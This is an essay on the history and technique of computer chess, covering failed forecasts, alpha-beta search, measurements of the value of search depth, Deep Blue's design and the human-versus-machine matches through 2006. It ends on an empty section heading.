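The best-known forecast came from people who expected human-like methods to succeed quickly. Simon (1998), in *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, recalled that he and Newell made it at a meeting on operations research in 1957 and published it the following year. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints their prediction that within ten years a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". Simon and Newell's evidence included a program that played a fair game of checkers and several that could play rudimentary chess. Ten years later Mac Hack could beat most casual players, but no computer beat the world champion in a match until thirty years after the deadline.

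In the foreword to the volume with Thompson's preface, Marsland and Schaeffer blamed the failure of this forecast on the complexity of human thought and the difficulty of modelling it. That is a good explanation of why Simon and Newell's own approach was slow, but not of why chess programs in general took so long. The machines that eventually succeeded did not model human thought. They needed faster hardware and better search.

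David Levy, a Scottish international master, bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. The usual account is that he made the bet with John McCarthy and the British researcher Donald Michie, and that others joined later, though Regan names Newell as the other party. Levy's rating of 2380 was well short of a grandmaster's. In 1976 he wrote that he would win even if the period were extended by another ten years. He doubted that a program would reach the standard of an international master before the end of the century, citing the lack of conceptual progress over two decades, and he called the idea of an electronic world champion science fiction. He won the bet in 1978, beating the program Chess 4.7 by 3½ to 1½.

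In 1977, Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and chess master, thought a program of the day could beat a master only if the master made a once-a-year blunder, perhaps while drunk and playing fifty opponents at once. Chess 4.7 showed he was wrong the next year by winning one game at tournament speed in its match with Levy.

In December 1989 Levy lost to the machine Deep Thought by four games to nil. Programs had beaten their first grandmasters about a year earlier. Levy's forecast was therefore wrong by more than a decade, and programs had improved without the kind of conceptual progress he thought was missing. Yet in the volume that Thompson introduced, Levy still argued that programs would need a new form of chess knowledge to beat Kasparov.

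Experts close to the leading programs also underestimated them. Schaeffer said in the 1991 panel by Levinson and colleagues that conventional methods would not be enough to beat the world champion in a match for a long time. He said it was still easy to set up a position that a computer could not understand at all, even if it were a thousand times faster. Marsland expected the champion to lose an informal game within ten years and a twelve-game match within twenty-five. Kasparov lost his six-game match in 1997.

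Schaeffer was probably right about the positions, but a human opponent has to reach one from the opening, against a machine whose moves may lead elsewhere, and avoid every tactical mistake along the way. A gap in a program's understanding makes it lose a match only if the opponent can exploit the gap often enough to make up for his own errors.

### The step that failed

The psychologists were right that humans need conceptual understanding to play chess well. Marsland and Björnsson list kinds of knowledge that the best programs of 1997 lacked entirely, including long-term planning, the coordination of pieces and a sense of lasting weaknesses. They say that no human player could reach master strength without this knowledge, but that programs partly compensate for the lack of it with deep, exhaustive search. If that is true, the argument went wrong in assuming that any strong player needs this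 understanding because humans do.

People need the understanding because they calculate so slowly. Someone who examines only a few dozen positions before each move must choose them extremely well. Marsland and Björnsson credit Deep Blue with 50 to 100 billion positions per move, at least a billion times as many as the master in Shannon's example. A machine with that capacity can play well even if it spends nearly all its effort on pointless moves. The enormous size of the complete tree obscured this possibility. No player can search to the end, so the relevant comparison is between how far ahead the machine and its opponent can see, and a number like 10^120 does not help with that.

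Shannon's estimate for six plies was more relevant but too pessimistic. He counted every position, and alpha-beta pruning can reach the same decision while skipping most of them. According to Marsland and Björnsson, it examines about the square root of the full number in the best case. For Shannon's billion positions, that is some tens of thousands, which would cut the 16 minutes to a fraction of a second.

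The winning programs did contain understanding, in their evaluation functions, and a defender of the argument could point to this. A program that knew only the rules would be hopeless. But the knowledge that Marsland and Björnsson found in the programs of 1997 consisted of basic concepts such as material, mobility, pawn structure, king safety and control of the centre. Shannon had included nearly all of these in the appendix to his paper almost fifty years earlier. Programmers spent decades learning to weigh them much better, but they did not need a new concept to represent them.

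Advice from strong players did not always improve Deep Thought. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of its designers, told the panel of Levinson and colleagues that capable players had revised the program's evaluation function several times without significant gains, and that some revisions had made it weaker. He preferred to specify which features mattered and use statistics from a large collection of good games to help determine how much each one mattered. If human understanding was what the program lacked, adding more of it should have helped more reliably.

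One could also broaden "understanding" to mean whatever enables a player to find good moves. Every strong program then has it by definition, and the argument no longer gives any reason to expect a new concept. Shannon foresaw this kind of dispute, writing that a skilful chess machine would force people either to admit that thinking can be mechanised or to restrict what they mean by thinking. Hofstadter chose the second option. In the profile excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he grants that Deep Blue plays very good chess but denies that this reveals anything about how people play or how Kasparov sees a chessboard. He is right about that, but he must then give up his 1979 speculation that a program that could beat everyone would need a mind like ours.

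## How tree search chooses a move and what extra depth buys

Full-width programs rely on a few techniques that make it practical to consider every legal move. The most important are minimax, which uses scores to choose a move, and alpha-beta pruning, which avoids most of the search. Programmers had both by the end of the 1950s and added most of the others over the next fifteen years.

### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

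Marsland and Björnsson trace minimax to the founders of game theory, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proposed it in the 1940s. If White has three legal moves, A, B and C, and Black has three replies to each, the engine plays out all nine pairs of moves and scores the resulting positions, with higher numbers better for White.

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Value of the move |
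|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 5, 8 | 3 |
| B | 2, 9, 6 | 2 |
| C | 6, 4, 7 | 4 |

Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, so each of White's moves is worth the minimum of its row. White then chooses the move with the highest minimum, which is C. The 9 after move B doesn't affect White's choice, because Black would never allow it. In a deeper tree, the engine works back from the last ply to the first in the same way, taking the minimum wherever Black moves and the maximum wherever White does.

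Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same decision by scoring fewer positions. Suppose the engine goes through the table row by row, from left to right. Row A shows that White can get at least 3. The first reply to B scores 2, so Black can hold B to 2 or less whatever the other replies score, and B cannot be better than A. The engine therefore skips the 9 and the 6. Whatever those two values were, White's best move would still be C, with a value of 4. The engine has to score all three replies to C, because none of them scores 3 or less, which brings the total to seven positions instead of nine.

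The saving depends on the order in which the engine examines the moves. If it started with C, it would have a score of 4 to compare against and could reject both A and B after scoring one reply to each, so it would score only five positions. In the order B, A, C, it would have to score all nine.

In deeper trees the engine keeps two limits, alpha and beta, which give the method its name. Alpha is the score the side to move can already secure elsewhere, and beta is the most the opponent needs to concede. In Regan's example, beta is 6 and the engine finds a move worth 7. The opponent has a better option earlier in the line and will avoid this position, so the engine can ignore the position's remaining moves.

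If the engine always tries the best move first, the number of final positions it must score is

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

where b is the number of moves in each position, d is the depth in plies, and the two kinds of bracket mean rounding up and rounding down. The formula has two main terms because the engine has to prove two things. To show that White can get no more than the final score, it must try every White move but needs only one good Black reply to each. White moves on ⌈d/2⌉ of the plies, which gives the first term. To show that White can get no less, it needs only one good White move at each turn but must try every Black reply, which gives the second. One line, the best play for both sides, belongs to both proofs, and the formula subtracts it once.

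The formula gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 for the small tree above, as in the example. It gives 42,875 + 42,875 − 1 = 85,749 for 35 moves per position and six plies, compared with about 1.8 billion for plain minimax.

The amount of work added by one more ply varies. In the best case, going from five plies to six roughly doubles the number of final positions, while going from six to seven multiplies it by 18. Two plies together always multiply the number by about 35, so a single ply multiplies it by √35, or about 6, on average. Regan gives the same figure for typical chess positions with good cutoffs. Without pruning, each ply would multiply the number by 35.

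The basic idea of alpha-beta was known by 1958, and Newell, Shaw and Simon's program used a weaker form of it. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore described its full power in 1975.

### Finding good moves early

In practice, an engine can get close to the best case by starting with a good guess at the best move, and programs have several quick ways to make one. They try captures early, because an obvious capture refutes many bad moves. They also save "killer" moves, which have refuted one line, and try them first in neighbouring lines because they often refute those too.

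Iterative deepening supplies a better guess. The engine searches one ply deep, then starts again at two, then three, each time trying the best line from the previous round first. If each round takes six times as long as the one before, all the earlier rounds together add only about a fifth to the time of the last. Marsland and Björnsson report that, because the moves are better ordered, the program often examines fewer positions in total than if it had gone straight to the final depth. The engine also always has a move ready when its time runs out.

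A transposition table prevents the engine from repeating work. Different sequences of moves often lead to the same position. If White advances the king's pawn two squares, Black does the same and White brings out the king's knight, the position is the same as if White had moved the knight first and the pawn second. The engine stores the score of each position it has searched, the depth of that search and the best move it found. When it reaches the position again, it can use the stored score if the earlier search was deep enough. Otherwise, it can try the stored move first.

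To look positions up quickly, programmers assign a random 64-bit number to each of the 768 combinations of a kind of piece and a square, with a few more for castling rights and similar details. The engine combines the numbers that apply to a position into a single key. A move changes only a few of the numbers that apply, so the engine updates the key almost instantly. Mac Hack already had a table of this kind in the 1960s, according to Marsland's history in the volume that Thompson introduced.

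Programmers kept refining the search, for example by testing only whether each alternative beats the best move so far, which takes less work than calculating its exact value. The Chessprogramming wiki quotes John Fishburn, who worked at Bell Labs, recalling that this made Thompson's machine Belle one and a half times as fast.

### Scoring one position

The evaluation function provides the scores at the ends of the lines. A square's name consists of a letter for its column, from a to h, and a number for its row, counted from White's side. In one example ending, White has a king on g1, a rook on d1 and pawns on a2, f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a bishop on e6 and pawns on a7, b7, f7, g7 and h7.

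A simple function might count 100 points for a pawn, 330 for a bishop and 500 for a rook. It subtracts 20 for an isolated pawn, one with no friendly pawn on a neighbouring column, and adds 5 for every square to which a rook or bishop can move. White's pieces are worth 900 points and Black's 830. White has one isolated pawn, on a2, and Black has none. White's rook can move to twelve squares and Black's bishop to nine. White's advantage is therefore 900 − 830 − 20 + 15 = 65 points, or about two thirds of a pawn.

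The function gives this score regardless of whose turn it is. But if it is White's turn, White can checkmate by moving the rook to d8, since Black's own pawns block the king's escape. If it is Black's turn, the bishop can take the undefended pawn on a2, which reduces White's score to 5, the lowest Black can make it in one move. An engine that looked only one ply ahead would therefore take the pawn, and White would mate on the next move. A two-ply search finds the mate and rejects the capture.

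Every club player knows this mating pattern. The engine needs no record of it, because searching one ply deeper is enough to avoid the mistake. Many of the standard situations Shannon wanted to describe to the machine are tactical facts like this one, which a deep enough search can work out each time they arise.

### The horizon effect

In the 1970s Berliner coined the term "horizon effect" for the best-known weakness of fixed-depth search. An engine scores the final position of a line as if nothing were about to happen, even when the search has stopped halfway through an exchange of queens, as in Shannon's example.

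The effect can also make an engine give up material needlessly. Suppose Black's bishop is trapped and White will capture it on the sixth ply. A six-ply search detects the loss. But if Black first advances a pawn to attack a white piece, White has to use a move to capture the pawn, which delays the loss of the bishop to the eighth ply, outside the search. The engine now sees only the loss of a pawn, so it prefers this line. It may do the same with another pawn on the next turn, and it eventually loses the bishop as well as the pawns.

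This was a serious objection to full-width search, because searching deeper only moves the horizon further away. The first remedy, quiescence search, goes back to Shannon's rule for ending a line. After the normal search ends, the engine considers only captures, and sometimes other violent moves such as promotions, until the position is calm. Neither player has to capture, so at each step the side to move can instead accept the current score. Most positions offer few captures, so the extra search is narrow. In the queen exchange, the search now includes the recapture, and the supposed gain disappears.

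Other remedies extend the search along particular lines. Programs commonly add a ply when a player recaptures a piece or has to escape from check. In Belle, getting out of check did not count as a ply, so a series of checks could carry the search well past its nominal depth. Deep Thought's designers introduced singular extensions in the late 1980s. With these, the engine searches a move more deeply if it is far better than all the others in the position, to verify its score, because the score of the whole line depends on it.

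These remedies work best when the danger consists of captures and checks. In the rook ending above, a one-ply search followed by captures alone would still take the pawn on a2, because the mating move captures nothing. No list of violent moves covers every case, and a slow attack on a trapped piece may contain no violent move until it is too late, so the horizon effect is a permanent flaw. How much it weakens play depends on how often something decisive lies just beyond the search depth, and on whether the opponent can see it.

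### The turn to full-width search

Slate and Atkin gave up selective search even though Northwestern University's programs had used it to win the first three North American computer championships, from 1970 to 1972. They had about four months to write a new program for the 1973 event, and one that searched every move was much easier to debug. It also made tournaments less stressful, since they had found it hard to predict which moves the selective program would play and why. The new program turned out to be just as fast, because not having to choose which moves to search saved enough time to search them all.

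None of those practical reasons depends on a discovery about chess or thinking. The new program, Chess 4.0, won the 1973 championship. At the first world computer championship, in Stockholm in 1974, it lost to Chaos and finished second to the Soviet program Kaissa, with which it drew an exhibition game. Its successor, Chess 4.6, won the world title in 1977 and beat Kaissa in an exhibition game. Both programs had faster computers by then. Marsland took the result as a sign that the Northwestern program had undergone far more development and testing, so it does not clearly show the value of speed.

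Thompson and his colleague Joe Condon at Bell Labs pursued speed more directly. Belle began as ordinary software that examined about 200 positions per second. They moved its routines for generating moves, evaluating positions and storing results into special circuits, and by the early 1980s it examined about 160,000 per second. To save time, the hardware first made a quick estimate based mainly on material, which was often enough to rule out a line without the slower, complete evaluation. Belle cost $17,000, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. It won the North American championship five times and earned the title of chess master in 1983.

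According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 1983, This Bell Labs Computer Was the First Machine to Become a Chess Master*, Belle at first searched four plies and reached eight by the time of its first title in 1978. By a rough calculation, alpha-beta pruning about doubled the depth that the hardware could reach. At its later speed, Belle could examine about 29 million positions in three minutes, the average time for a tournament move. With perfect ordering, alpha-beta requires about 3 million final positions for eight plies and about 54 million for nine, so Belle could have completed eight plies but not nine. Plain minimax at the same speed would have reached only four, because a fifth ply brings the total to more than 50 million positions.

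By 1997 most programs were no longer purely full-width. They used the null-move heuristic, which Marsland and Björnsson call the most common method of discarding moves that might matter. The engine lets one side pass, then searches the position to a reduced depth. If that side is still doing well enough for a cutoff, some real move would almost certainly do as well, and the engine abandons the line. This reasoning fails in zugzwang, where a player would rather pass because every move makes the position worse, so programs usually turn the heuristic off in the endgame. The heuristic makes the search selective, as it was in early programs, but the engine drops lines based on a shallower search rather than a judgement about which moves look promising.

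### Measuring the value of a ply

Thompson isolated the effect of search depth by making Belle play against itself, with one side limited to a shallower search. Matches between different programs could not do this because the programs also differed in their evaluation functions, computers and opening preparation. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) describes Thompson's experiment and those that followed it.

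In the first, published in 1982, Thompson used six versions of Belle, searching from three to eight plies. Versions one ply apart played 20 games against each other, 100 games in all. Each extra ply added 246 rating points on average, or about 1,230 points from three plies to eight. Condon and Thompson published a second experiment in 1983 with versions searching from four to nine plies. Every version played every other, 20 games per pair and 300 in all, and each extra ply added 217 points on average. Other programmers later got similar figures.

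| Program | Published | Depths in plies | Games per match | Average gain per ply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belle | 1982 | 3–8 | 20 | 246 |
| Belle | 1983 | 4–9 | 20 | 217 |
| Hitech | 1990 | 4–9 | 16 | 195 |
| Lotech | 1990 | 4–9 | 16 | 232 |
| Phoenix | 1996 | 3–9 | 20 | 228 |
| The Turk | 1997 | 3–9 | 80 | 200 |

Lotech was a version of Berliner's Hitech with much of the chess knowledge removed. It gained more from each extra ply of search than Hitech did. We would expect this if search can partly replace knowledge, but there were so few games that the difference could be chance.

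Nearly everyone expected the gains from extra depth to shrink as searches got deeper, because each deeper search should find less that a slightly shallower one had missed. Thompson's first experiment showed no such decline. His second showed a possible decline from six plies onwards, while The Turk's results were slight evidence against one.

None of these experiments played enough games to establish the shape of the curve. Suppose one version beats another by 15 points to 5 in a 20-game match, a difference of 191 rating points. By Heinz's error calculation, the true difference could be anything from about 40 to nearly 480. An average over several matches is more reliable, so it is safe to say that a ply was worth a great deal at these depths. But finding the shape of the curve requires comparing one match with the next, and the uncertainty in that comparison is larger than the effect. Heinz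 estimated that each match would need at least 1,000 games.

In 1985 Monroe Newborn, who organised the early North American championships, proposed a way to estimate the value of extra depth without playing games. He hypothesised that when a deeper search changes an engine's choice of move, the new move is usually better, so how often the choice changes should indicate how much strength the extra depth adds. He had Belle search 447 positions from real games to a depth of 11 plies, and the pattern of changes agreed closely with Thompson's ratings.

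The shortcut gave less consistent results at greater depths. In 1997 Robert Hyatt and Newborn had the program Crafty search 347 positions to 14 plies. From the ninth ply onwards, each new ply still changed its chosen move in 15 to 17 per cent of positions, with hardly any decline. Heinz found about the same rate in his own program down to 16 plies. But Schröder (2002), in *The law of diminishing returns*, reported that his engine Rebel found a new best move less than 2 per cent of the time from 16 plies on. His figures came from the engine's running count of its own searches, and the others from fixed sets of test positions, which may explain part of the gap.

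The hypothesis itself also has a weakness, because a change of move is not necessarily an improvement. A quiet position may have three moves of almost equal value, and an engine can switch among them with each extra ply of search without playing any better.

Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997), in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, summarised earlier experiments as showing that a program searching one ply deeper than its opponent scores roughly 80 per cent, or about 240 rating points. Researchers had already found that the benefit shrinks with depth in Othello and checkers. Junghanns and colleagues argued that it also shrinks in chess, but that the decline is hidden because the programs make frequent errors and play very long games against themselves. Heinz did not think their evidence was strong enough, and ran a much larger experiment.

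Heinz had Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs of the time, play 14,650 games between versions that searched one ply apart, with 1,050 to 3,000 games in each match. He first checked that the opening positions were fair with another 2,500 games between identical versions. Going from five plies to six gained 159 points, and the next six plies gained 169, 137, 118, 112, 101 and 84. Heinz had 95 per cent confidence that the ninth to twelfth plies added less than the earlier ones. Haworth (2003), in *Self-Play: Statistical Significance*, recalculated the confidence levels and found them higher than Heinz had thought.

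As the gains from extra depth declined, the deeper version's wins fell from 56 to 36 per cent and its draws rose from about 31 to 52 per cent, while its losses stayed at about 11 per cent at nearly every depth. Extra depth protected it from losing as well as before, but the shallower version had become good enough to draw more games.

Fritz's plies were not quite the same as Belle's, because Fritz kept all its pruning and extensions. Its "twelve-ply" search examined some lines less deeply than twelve plies and others more deeply, so its results cannot simply be treated as the later part of Belle's curve. Guid and Bratko (2007), in *Factors Affecting Diminishing Returns for Searching Deeper*, studied more than 40,000 positions from grandmasters' games and found that the decline also depends on the value of the position and the quality of the engine's evaluation function, so there may be no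 single curve for chess.

### From speed to rating points

These measurements can be used to estimate how much a faster computer raises a program's rating. If each ply multiplies the work by 6, doubling the speed adds log 2 / log 6 plies, or about 0.39. That adds 84 rating points at 217 points per ply, or 95 at the 246 points per ply from Thompson's first experiment.

Two experiments measured the effect of speed directly. The parallel program Zugzwang gained an average of 109 points per doubling over nine successive doublings. The gain showed no sign of shrinking, although each match had only 50 games. The program TechMate gained an average of 156 points per doubling of its thinking time in nearly 7,000 games, and the gain shrank slightly at longer times. Both figures are higher than the estimate from Belle. The programs may have needed less than six times the work for each extra ply, or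 each extra ply may have added more points.

The factor of 6 has since fallen. A participant in the forum discussion *History has shown that one gets 200 elo for each ply* puts it at about 2 for programs that use the null move and similar reductions. Doubling the speed then adds a whole nominal ply, but each of these plies adds less playing strength because the search skips more of the tree.

All of these ratings probably exaggerate how much depth helps against other opponents. Two versions of an engine have the same evaluation function, so they misjudge the same positions. The deeper version finds nearly everything the shallower one does, plus some extra tactics, and tactics decide their games. A strong human makes different mistakes and can aim for positions that the engine misjudges at any feasible depth. Heinz noted that the size of rating differences from self-play was an unresolved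 question, though he considered self-play the best method available.

A more recent measurement avoids part of this problem by using a different engine as the opponent. In a forum post that has not been peer reviewed, Alsakka (2026) varies the amount of search while keeping a small neural network's evaluation fixed, and rates it by playing games against the engine Stockfish at graded strengths. The network rated 2448 without search and 2734 with 800 simulated lines per move. After that it gained about 55 points for each doubling, up to 12,800 lines, and had not levelled off. The search method differs from Belle's, so the gain per doubling is not directly comparable, but the result shows that extra search can keep adding strength against an opponent that does not share the engine's evaluation.

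Programmers could therefore make their programs play better by making them search faster, and the ideas they needed for this were old. Minimax dates from the 1940s, quiescence search from Shannon's 1950 paper, and alpha-beta from the 1950s. Transposition tables were in use by 1967, and iterative deepening and killer moves by the mid-1970s. Alpha-beta has some claim to be the programming breakthrough that champion chess needed. If it gave Belle four extra plies, it added nearly 900 rating points by the measurements of 1983. But it predates what Dreyfus, Levy and Hofstadter wrote about what programs lacked.

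In the early 1980s, nobody could know whether the gains from deeper search would stop before programs reached the champion's level. In 1997, Marsland and Björnsson still expected that each further ply would help less and that major improvements would have to come from chess knowledge. Others expected the gains to stop altogether. Rebel's *time odds matches*, a page on that engine's website, cites predictions from the 1990s, which proved wrong, that every game between top engines would be a draw once they searched 14 plies.

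An extrapolation from Belle shows how much the uncertainty mattered. Belle's American rating in 1983 was 2250, about 600 points below Kasparov's later peak if we ignore the differences between the American and international scales. At 217 points per ply, a machine with Belle's knowledge would need to search 2.8 plies deeper to close the gap. That would take about 140 times the speed, or 23 million positions per second. If a ply was worth only half as much against humans, the machine would need about 20,000 times the speed, or more than 3 billion positions per second. Deep Blue's speed in 1997 was between the two. If hardware doubled in speed every two years, machines would reach the first speed in 1997 and the second in about 2012.

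## Deep Blue and the matches that humans lost

Hsu (1999) recalls in *IBM's Deep Blue chess grandmaster chips* that one of his goals in designing Deep Thought with colleagues was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran about a thousand times faster. Their later machine, Deep Blue, beat Kasparov in 1997 while examining 200 million positions per second, about 1,250 times as many as Belle in the early 1980s. But by then Hsu had stopped treating speed as the main goal.

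### The parts of the machine

In 1997 Deep Blue consisted of 30 IBM workstations connected by a fast network, each controlling 16 custom chess chips. Each chip generated moves, scored positions and ran its own alpha-beta search at 2 to 2.5 million positions per second. A general-purpose computer would have needed to run about 100 billion instructions per second to match the speed of one chip. Together the 480 chips could in theory have examined about a billion positions per second, but they sustained a fifth of that.

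Each chip found moves with an 8-by-8 grid of circuits, one for each square. To find captures, the circuits sent a signal from every piece of the side to move along the lines it attacked. They picked the most valuable enemy piece reached, then sent a second signal back from its square to find the least valuable attacker. The chip therefore tried captures such as pawn takes queen first, which gave alpha-beta search the good move order it depends on. Hsu took the basic method from Belle and added circuits that directly generated checks and escapes from check.

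Deep Blue divided each search between software and chips. In a 12-ply search, one workstation searched the first four plies, which turned one position into about a thousand. All 30 workstations then searched those positions four plies further, and the chips searched the last four plies and the exchanges that followed. The software handled less than one per cent of the positions but controlled two thirds of the depth, so it could use slow, complicated rules for extending the search. In 1997 it followed forcing lines to about 40 plies.

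Like Belle, the chips first made a quick estimate of each position and calculated the full score only when they had to. About 15 per cent of positions needed this slower stage at realistic depths. It scanned the board column by column for features such as pins, trapped pieces and weak pawns. If a king had not yet castled, the chip calculated its safety on the kingside, on the queenside and in the centre, and weighted the three results by how easy castling still was and how the three destinations compared. Hsu thought this evaluation function was probably more complicated than any other in the computer chess literature.

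| Part | Earlier form | Kind of advance | Hsu's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess chips | Belle's special circuits | Engineering | They supplied most of the computing power |
| Parallel search | Cray Blitz on a supercomputer | Engineering | Speed was important but secondary |
| Search extensions | Deep Thought's singular extensions | Refinement | Carrying them further would probably have added significant strength |
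| Evaluation function | Shannon's features, Chess 4.5's two-stage scoring | Refinement on a much larger scale | Chess knowledge came before speed |
| Grandmaster help | Advice to earlier programs | Human labour | Useful for improving the evaluation function |

None of these parts was a new idea about how a machine should choose a move. Hsu traced the design to Shannon and described all the chess machines of his day as "clones of Chess 4.5 in one way or another".

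Hsu got some evidence by accident that the chips' advantage did not come only from speed. Early in 1997, a hardware bug and a slow clock reduced one chip to between 7 and 14 per cent of its normal speed, about as fast as the best commercial program on a personal computer. The chip still won all ten games against two top commercial programs. Hsu calculated with about 95 per cent confidence that it was at least 200 rating points stronger. Since the speeds were similar, the difference must have come from what the chip did with each position and how it directed the search. But Hsu warned that the chips had repeatedly exploited the same weaknesses in the commercial programs, so the result did not measure the chips' strength against other opponents.

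### What changed between 1996 and 1997

Kasparov first played Deep Blue in Philadelphia in 1996. According to the press report *Kasparov vs. DEEP BLUE*, each side had two hours for its first 40 moves, an average of three minutes per move. The match stood at 2–2 after four games. Kasparov then identified the machine's weaknesses and won the last two games easily. Hsu had seen the same thing happen in 1984, when David Levy beat Cray Blitz 4–0 by exploiting typical computer weaknesses, although the two were of comparable strength.

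Hsu responded by putting as much chess knowledge as possible on the chip. He also made the weight of each feature adjustable from software so that the team could respond when a new weakness appeared during a match. They changed the weights between games in 1997. The programmers could have made the system two to four times faster by working more on the software, but they spent that time on chess knowledge.

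Hsu concluded from the 1996 match that speed alone was not enough. The two matches are weak evidence for that, because the 1997 machine was also about twice as fast as the 1996 one. Chance could also easily account for the rise in Deep Blue's score from 2 points out of 6 to 3½. The test with the slowed chip is better evidence that knowledge mattered, though only for games against other programs.

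### The objections to the 1997 result

Kasparov came to the rematch in New York in May 1997 with his rating at an all-time high of 2820, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, an account of the match. He won the first game, lost the second, drew the next three, and lost the sixth in 19 moves.

Six games are weak evidence of which player is stronger. Deep Blue scored 3½ out of 6, the expected result for a player rated about 60 points above Kasparov, so Hsu put its performance at about 2875. He added that nobody could take the figure too seriously. By a rough calculation, if half of all games end in draws, a machine as strong as Kasparov would win a six-game match about 39 per cent of the time, and a machine 100 points weaker would still win about 9 per cent.

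Deep Blue's two wins also depended heavily on Kasparov's decisions. He resigned the second game in a position he could possibly have drawn, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*. In the sixth, he chose a pawn move that allowed White to sacrifice a knight. He knew the sacrifice was very strong, but he assumed that a machine would retreat the knight rather than give it up without seeing a concrete gain. Deep Blue sacrificed it at once, and Kasparov concluded that the grandmasters on the IBM team had already put the move into its opening database. If so, he was lost on the eighth move mainly because of human preparation, not Deep Blue's search or evaluation.

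Kasparov accused the Deep Blue team of cheating after a move in the second game. According to ChessBase's *Deep Blue's cheating move*, he suspected that a grandmaster had chosen it. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan called it "an incredibly refined move" that strengthened White's defences while White was already ahead. IBM refused to show Kasparov the machine's logs during the match. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, compares this to refusing to let an opponent bug a hotel room. The logs later became available, and Silver (2015), in *Komodo 8*, compared them with the analysis of a modern engine, which also found a win that Kasparov had missed. The move's refinement is poor evidence of human help, because the team had just spent a year working on the machine's positional judgement.

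Accounts differ on why there was no third match. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Kasparov demanded one, but IBM declined and retired the machine. *In a Deep Blue funk over Kasparov* (2000) reports that Hsu, in an open letter of January 2000, said Kasparov had challenged IBM for two years and then effectively backed down. Deep Blue never competed again, so its full version played only six games after the redesign. Those games show that a machine could beat the champion in a match, but they don't establish whether Deep Blue was the stronger player.

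### From drawn matches to Kramnik's defeat

Other machines can answer the question that Deep Blue left open. Here are the main matches at tournament speed, with the human score first.

| Year | Human side | Machine side | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Kasparov | Deep Blue | 4–2 |
| 1997 | Kasparov | Deep Blue | 2½–3½ |
| 2002 | Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 4–4 |
| 2003 | Kasparov | Deep Junior | 3–3 |
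| 2003 | Kasparov | X3D Fritz | 2–2 |
| 2005 | Adams | Hydra | ½–5½ |
| 2005 | Khalifman, Ponomariov, Kasimdzhanov | Hydra, Junior, Fritz | 4–8 |
| 2006 | Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 2–4 |

The draws of 2002 and 2003 partly vindicate those who doubted the 1997 result, because they show that a well-prepared champion could still draw a match against the best programs five years after Deep Blue. Hsu had hoped that a desktop machine with one of his chips might beat the champion in a formal match as early as 2000. Programs in these years also did better against humans in fast games. In 1998 (Hsu's article misprints the date as 1988), Viswanathan Anand, then second in the world rankings, lost 4½–1½ to a program on a personal computer in blitz and other shortened games, but beat it 1½–½ at tournament speed.

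Preparation seems to have made much of the difference. In ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra* (2005), the grandmaster John Nunn says that Kramnik had insisted on getting a copy of the program he would play several months before a match. The chess writer Mig Greengard recalls that teams of assistants spent months looking for weaknesses in the programs Kasparov and Kramnik would face.

Michael Adams, then ranked seventh in the world, had none of these advantages against Hydra in June 2005. Hydra ran on 32 processors with special hardware, so nobody could give him a copy, and he had a full tournament schedule. Nunn had expected him to score 1½ points, but he scored only half a point, by drawing one game from an essentially lost position. On the same assumptions as before, a machine no stronger than Adams would do this well only about once in 300 matches, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation.

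It is less clear how much stronger Hydra was. A score of 5½ out of 6 corresponds to a lead of about 417 rating points, which would put Hydra well above 3000. Lorenz, Donninger and colleagues (2020), who include Hydra's builders, claim that it had passed 3000 a year earlier. The statistician Jeff Sonas thought such calculations were misleading for so few games. His own method, which accounts for the length of a match, rated Hydra at about 2850 based on this match alone, and Deep Blue at 2806 based on its win over Kasparov.

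Greengard saw no extraordinary moves in Hydra's play and thought that a narrow win over a well-prepared Adams would have proved more. But he noticed that a strong grandmaster could now lose repeatedly without blundering, which was relatively new. Hydra mostly kept its positions sound, and its calculation eventually won. If a human's only chance is to reach positions that the machine misjudges, Adams had very few chances against Hydra.

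Engines also did well against top players on ordinary computers. Nunn was more impressed by a team event in Bilbao in 2004, in which Fritz, on a laptop from a local department store, scored 3½ out of 4 against Ruslan Ponomariov, Veselin Topalov and Sergey Karjakin. At a second Bilbao event in November 2005, three engines beat three former champions of FIDE, the international chess federation, by 8 points to 4. Fritz scored 2 out of 4. According to ChessBase's *Throwback Thursday* (2024), it again ran on a notebook computer, at about 1.6 million positions per second, less than one per cent of Deep Blue's speed.

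The second Bilbao event also showed the engines' remaining weaknesses. Junior shuffled its pieces for almost 50 moves in a completely blocked position against Ponomariov because it wrongly evaluated its position as slightly better. Fritz lost to him after playing a move that looked winning but whose refutation lay far beyond its search depth. That was the humans' only win in twelve games, and Ponomariov had nearly lost it by forgetting about a possible *en passant* capture. Schaeffer's 1991 point about positions that a computer cannot understand was still true, but such positions no longer came up often enough to prevent the humans from losing.

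Kramnik was the reigning world champion when he played Deep Fritz in late 2006. The program ran on an ordinary computer, and he had a copy to practise against. He lost two games and drew four. In one of the losses, he overlooked a mate in one move in a position he could have held, which is among the most famous blunders in chess. Had he drawn that game, he would have lost the match by only a point, so defenders of human chess could still call it close, much as they had in 1997.

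Taken together, though, the matches are hard to explain away. From 1997 to 2006 Kasparov and Kramnik played five matches against four different machines, won none of them, and scored 13½ points from 30 games. Other leading players did much worse. The end of 2006 is therefore a cautious date for when machines securely met the first standard, beating the champion at tournament speed. Kasparov prefers an earlier date, writing in an essay on a later program that humans stopped being able to compete with machines soon after his defeat. But they still could in 2003, when he drew two matches. By 2014 an engine on a smartphone could outperform Deep Blue, according to *Komodo 8* (Silver 2014), so suspicions about one move in 1997 can no longer affect the verdict.

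### Racing fruit flies

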